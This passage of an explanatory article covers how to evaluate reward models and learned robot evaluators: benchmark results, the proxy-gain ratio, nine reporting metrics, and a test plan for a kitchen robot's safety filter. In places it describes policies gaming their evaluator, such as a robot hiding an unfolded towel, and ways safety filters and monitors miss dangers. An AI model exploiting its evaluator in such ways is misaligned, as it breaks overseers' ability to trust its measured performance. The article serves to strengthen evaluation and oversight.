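| Precise instructions | 160 | Prefer the answer that obeys a rule, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 |
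| Mathematics | 183 | Prefer the correct solution | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | Judge correctly when an answer should comply or refuse | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | Prefer the answer that stays on the question | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Treat equally correct answers alike | 81.2 |

Reward models score about 20 points lower on this benchmark than on the original RewardBench, which used pairs of answers. Part of that difference probably comes from the format. A model that scores a good answer above a bad one 90 per cent of the time would score it above three bad ones only 73 per cent of the time (0.9³) if its errors were independent.

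The Ties subset is especially relevant to filters because it measures the distances between scores. For "Name a color of the rainbow", every correct color should score higher than every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the correct ones. Scores of 8, 7.5 and 7 for three correct colors and 3 for a wrong one meet both conditions. If the correct colors scored 8, 5 and 4 and the wrong one still scored 3, they would meet only the first condition, because the gap would be 1 and the spread 4. Training on those scores would push a language model towards one arbitrary color. The subset doesn't test a fixed threshold, because it compares scores only with one another.

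Researchers were still using the benchmark in June 2026. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which develops written guidance for language models that act as judges, left out the Ties subset because it didn't fit the method. It used 100 cases from each of the other five subsets to improve the guidance and the remaining 1,263 to test it. Keeping these cases separate matters because a test set loses its value once developers have tuned a system on it.

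Wu and colleagues' reWordBench (2025) is a more specialized benchmark for rewording. Malik and colleagues list it as a test of typos and cite it as evidence that reward models are surprisingly brittle. Razin and colleagues' tests with reworded mathematics answers support this for implicit reward models.

Malik and colleagues also checked whether a high benchmark score predicts good results in use. They had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers on seven other tests. The correlation between benchmark scores and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87. This is strong evidence that the benchmark predicts results when a filter selects from a small number of candidates. It doesn't cover selection from thousands, where rare errors matter more.

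Higher benchmark scores did not reliably lead to better results in training. The researchers used 17 reward models to train copies of the same language model, which started with an average score of 54.1 on a set of tasks. Reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good language models, close to the 60.3 of a comparison model trained with direct preference optimization. But performance dropped sharply when the reward model and the language model had different starting models, even if the reward model's benchmark score was high. Reward models trained on a different set of prompts also did worse. The result of training depends on how well the two models fit together, which a benchmark score for the reward model alone doesn't measure.

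An earlier study, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), found that the best reward models' scores on the original RewardBench were negatively correlated with the quality of the language models trained with them. In their survey, Liu and colleagues conclude that a reward model's accuracy may not match its performance in best-of-N selection, search or reinforcement learning, and recommend testing it in the way it will be used.

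### Why three measures of quality can disagree

In their survey of robot evaluators, Wan and colleagues found three measures of quality: how well the evaluator agrees with human labels, how well a policy trained with it performs, and how it behaves when something searches for its errors. Each measure uses a different set of candidates, so an evaluator can do well on one and badly on another.

An agreement test uses a fixed set of attempts, so its result applies only to attempts of that kind. *GE-Sim 2.0* (2026) shows this with a learned judge that decides from video whether a robot has completed a task. The judge is part of a simulator that generates video of what the robot's cameras would show. It was right 87 per cent of the time on recordings of real robots doing six tasks, but only 79 per cent of the time on generated video of the same tasks. The paper attributes the gap to flaws in the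 generated images.

The size of the gap is uncertain. There were only 120 real episodes, 20 for each task, so the margin of error on the 87 per cent is about six points. The plain average of the paper's six task results for generated video is 81 per cent rather than 79, perhaps because some tasks had more videos. For folding towels, the judge was slightly more accurate on generated video (65 per cent) than on recordings (60 per cent). The results still show that accuracy measured on recordings may not hold for generated video.

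The judge can also correctly assess a simulated video that misrepresents what the real robot would do. A policy's success or failure in the simulator matched the real robot's in 81 per cent of episodes. An engineer predicting the real robot's performance has to allow for the simulator's errors as well as the judge's.

Even a weak evaluator can improve training data. Suppose 40 per cent of a robot's attempts succeed, and the evaluator passes 65 per cent of the successes and 35 per cent of the failures. Out of 100 attempts, it passes 26 successes and 21 failures, so successes make up 55 per cent of what remains. A policy that imitates the filtered attempts learns from better examples, although the evaluator is wrong about a third of the time.

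*GE-Sim 2.0* tested this kind of filtering on real robots. Adding generated attempts that the judge had scored highly to the training data raised average success on three tasks from 41.7 to 56.7 per cent. If each policy had 20 trials per task, as in the paper's other tests, successes rose from 25 to 34 out of 60, which could be chance. The baseline policy was trained without any generated attempts, so the comparison doesn't separate the judge's contribution from the benefit of more data.

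Repeated training can reverse the benefit. A policy rewarded by the judge might learn to hold a towel so that it hides the unfolded part. This trick could have been so rare in the original attempts that it hardly affected the judge's agreement with people. According to Wan and colleagues, researchers have measured this gap between agreement and training results in language models but not yet in robots. None of the candidates behind the agreement rates and training results in their survey had been optimised to fool the evaluator, so these figures may all overstate how well the evaluator would work as a training reward.

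### Nine things to report about an evaluator

Wan and colleagues propose nine metrics that would let others check a claim about an evaluator. The first six in the table matter whenever a score selects among candidates, and the last three matter when a policy trains on the score or has to pass a check based on it.

| Metric | What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | The count of independent attempts for each condition | Readers can work out the margin of error |
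| Errors by type | Wrong passes and wrong rejections, with the number of labels behind each | The two errors have different costs |
| Source of the attempts | Whether a person, a script or the policy under test produced them | Accuracy may not carry over to another source |
| Agreement with people | How often the evaluator agrees with a person, and two people with each other | Human labels also contain errors |
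| Calibration | For each range of scores, the average score minus the actual success rate | A score of 0.8 should mean 80 per cent success |
| Transfer to another robot | The error on a new robot minus the error on the training robots | Shows whether the evaluator depends on one body |
| Proxy gain that transfers | The gain according to unseen evaluators divided by the gain according to the training evaluator | Shows how much of the improvement others confirm |
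| Error over training | The error on attempts by the first and last versions of the policy | Shows whether training made the evaluator less accurate |
| Wrong passes under search | Bad candidates that a deliberate search found and the evaluator passed | Shows where training may lead the policy |

Reporting errors by type is particularly important for a safety filter. If 20 of 1,000 proposed actions are dangerous, a filter that passes everything agrees with the labels 98 per cent of the time but blocks none of the dangerous actions. A filter that blocks 19 of the dangerous actions and 50 safe ones agrees only 94.9 per cent of the time, but is far more useful.

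A measured rate is more precise when it is based on more attempts. With 100 attempts, an agreement rate of 90 per cent has a margin of error of about six points, which is too wide to distinguish a 90 per cent evaluator from an 87 per cent one. With 2,500 attempts, the margin is about one point. These margins apply only if the attempts are independent. A hundred frames from the same video contain much less information than a hundred separate videos.

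Most of the first six metrics use numbers that researchers have already collected. Measuring error over training requires new labels, and labellers should apply the same standard to the first and last policies' attempts. Otherwise, a change in their standard could look like a change in the evaluator.

### How to read the proxy-gain ratio

When a policy trains against an evaluator, some of the increase in its score may be a real improvement and some may come from the evaluator's errors. Wan and colleagues suggest scoring the first and last versions of the policy twice, once with the training evaluator and once with a panel of evaluators that the policy never trained on. If the training evaluator reports a gain of 10 and the panel a gain of 3, the ratio is

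$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{panel}}}{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}} = \frac{3}{10} = 0.3$$

The panel confirms 30 per cent of the gain. A ratio of 1 would mean that the panel confirms the whole gain, and a negative ratio would mean that it rates the policy as worse than before. The panel can also check the individual attempts that the training evaluator passed. If the panel rejects a growing share of them as training continues, the policy is probably learning to exploit the training evaluator.

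Both gains need to be on the same scale, such as the percentage of attempts that pass, because ten points from one evaluator may be equivalent to two from another. The ratio is also unstable when the training gain is small. With a training gain of 0.5 points, a chance difference of one point in the panel's gain changes the ratio by 2. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both gains alongside the ratio.

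A more serious problem arises when the panel shares faults with the training evaluator. Each measured gain is the true gain plus the errors that inflate it. In the table, the panel's gain includes only the errors that both share, while the training evaluator's gain also includes its own errors.

| True gain | Shared error | Training evaluator's own error | Training evaluator's gain | Panel's gain | Ratio |
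|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 7 | 10 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 7 | 10 | 3 | 0.3 |
| −2 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 3 | 0.3 |
| −2 | 12 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |

A policy that improved by 3 and one that got worse by 2 can both have a ratio of 0.3. In the last row, the ratio is perfect even though the policy got worse. This could happen if all the evaluators learned from people who preferred longer answers and the policy learned to write longer answers. Adding evaluators trained on the same preferences wouldn't help.

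The ratio can also be too low. If the policy learns a good method that the panel has never seen, the panel may reject it and confirm only 3 points of a true gain of 10. A useful panel therefore includes evaluators with different training data and, where possible, different kinds of evidence, such as a sensor that weighs the water the robot poured. The best way to find out whether the panel is right is to check a small sample of outcomes carefully.

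### A test sequence for one filter

Suppose engineers have built a filter for a kitchen robot. Its evaluator uses the camera image to give each proposed movement a safety score. The robot carries out the movement if the score is above a threshold and otherwise stops. Different tests are useful before the robot enters a kitchen, while it works there, and each time the engineers retrain the robot or the filter.

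Before deployment, the engineers set the threshold and then test the filter on labelled movements, including many dangerous ones, that were not used to train it or choose the threshold. If the filter has a chance $p$ of passing a dangerous movement, the chance that it blocks all $n$ of them is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives $p \approx 3/n$. A filter that blocks all 300 dangerous movements in a test could therefore pass as many as 1 per cent of such movements. To lower that limit to 0.1 per cent, it would have to block all of about 3,000.

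Testers then repeat the test with one change at a time, such as a different kitchen layout, a displaced camera, a wet worktop or a new rule about which cupboards are off limits, and then with some of these changes together. If every hot pan in the training data was on the stove, they add cold pans on the stove and hot pans on the table. Each test should include the fallback, because stopping can be dangerous when the robot is holding a pan of hot oil over someone's arm. Finally, people who didn't build the filter search in simulation for dangerous movements that the filter allows.

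These tests can't detect a change nobody thought of or a danger the labellers don't recognise. The limit of $3/n$ applies only to movements like those in the test. If the search finds nothing, the filter may be sound or the search may have been too weak.

During operation, the runtime signals described earlier, such as disagreement between models and prediction errors, can warn of unfamiliar situations. They can miss cases in which the filter is confidently wrong, so people should also review a random sample of the movements it passed. If one passed movement in 1,000 is dangerous, a sample of 500 has only a 39 per cent chance of including one, and raising that chance to 95 per cent takes a sample of about 3,000.

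Blocked movements are harder to check because the robot never carried them out, so nobody knows what would have happened. The engineers can replay a sample of them in simulation or ask people to judge them. They can also track the share of movements that the filter blocks. A sudden rise suggests that something has changed, but a steady share is weak evidence that the filter is still reliable, since it may have started to block safe movements and pass an equal number of dangerous ones.

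Monitoring can still miss very rare dangers and harm that appears only later, such as food left to spoil. Reviewers who see only the camera images will miss whatever the images don't show. If the owner changes the rules and nobody tells the reviewers, they will approve movements the owner no longer wants.

After retraining the robot's policy, the engineers need new labels even if the filter hasn't changed, because the new policy proposes different movements. They compare the filter's errors on movements from the old and new policies and set the threshold again. If the new policy was trained on the filter's score, they also calculate the proxy-gain ratio.

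After retraining the filter, the engineers repeat the tests from before deployment and compare the old and new filters decision by decision. Two filters that each get 95 of 100 movements right may make entirely different errors, and the new errors may be worse. The engineers should also compare the new filter with the first version they approved, because losing one point at each retraining looks minor but adds up to ten points after ten retrainings.

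Some of the test cases should be new each time the filter is tested. Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 were less closely related for other developers' reward models than for their own. They suggest that some developers may have tuned their models to the older benchmark. An engineering team can unintentionally tune its filter to its own tests by keeping whichever version happens to score best.

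Tests after retraining can't reveal an error that the filter, the panel and the labellers all share. They also cover only the versions the engineers tested. If the policy keeps learning in the kitchen, it may find a dangerous movement that the filter passes and that no earlier version proposed.
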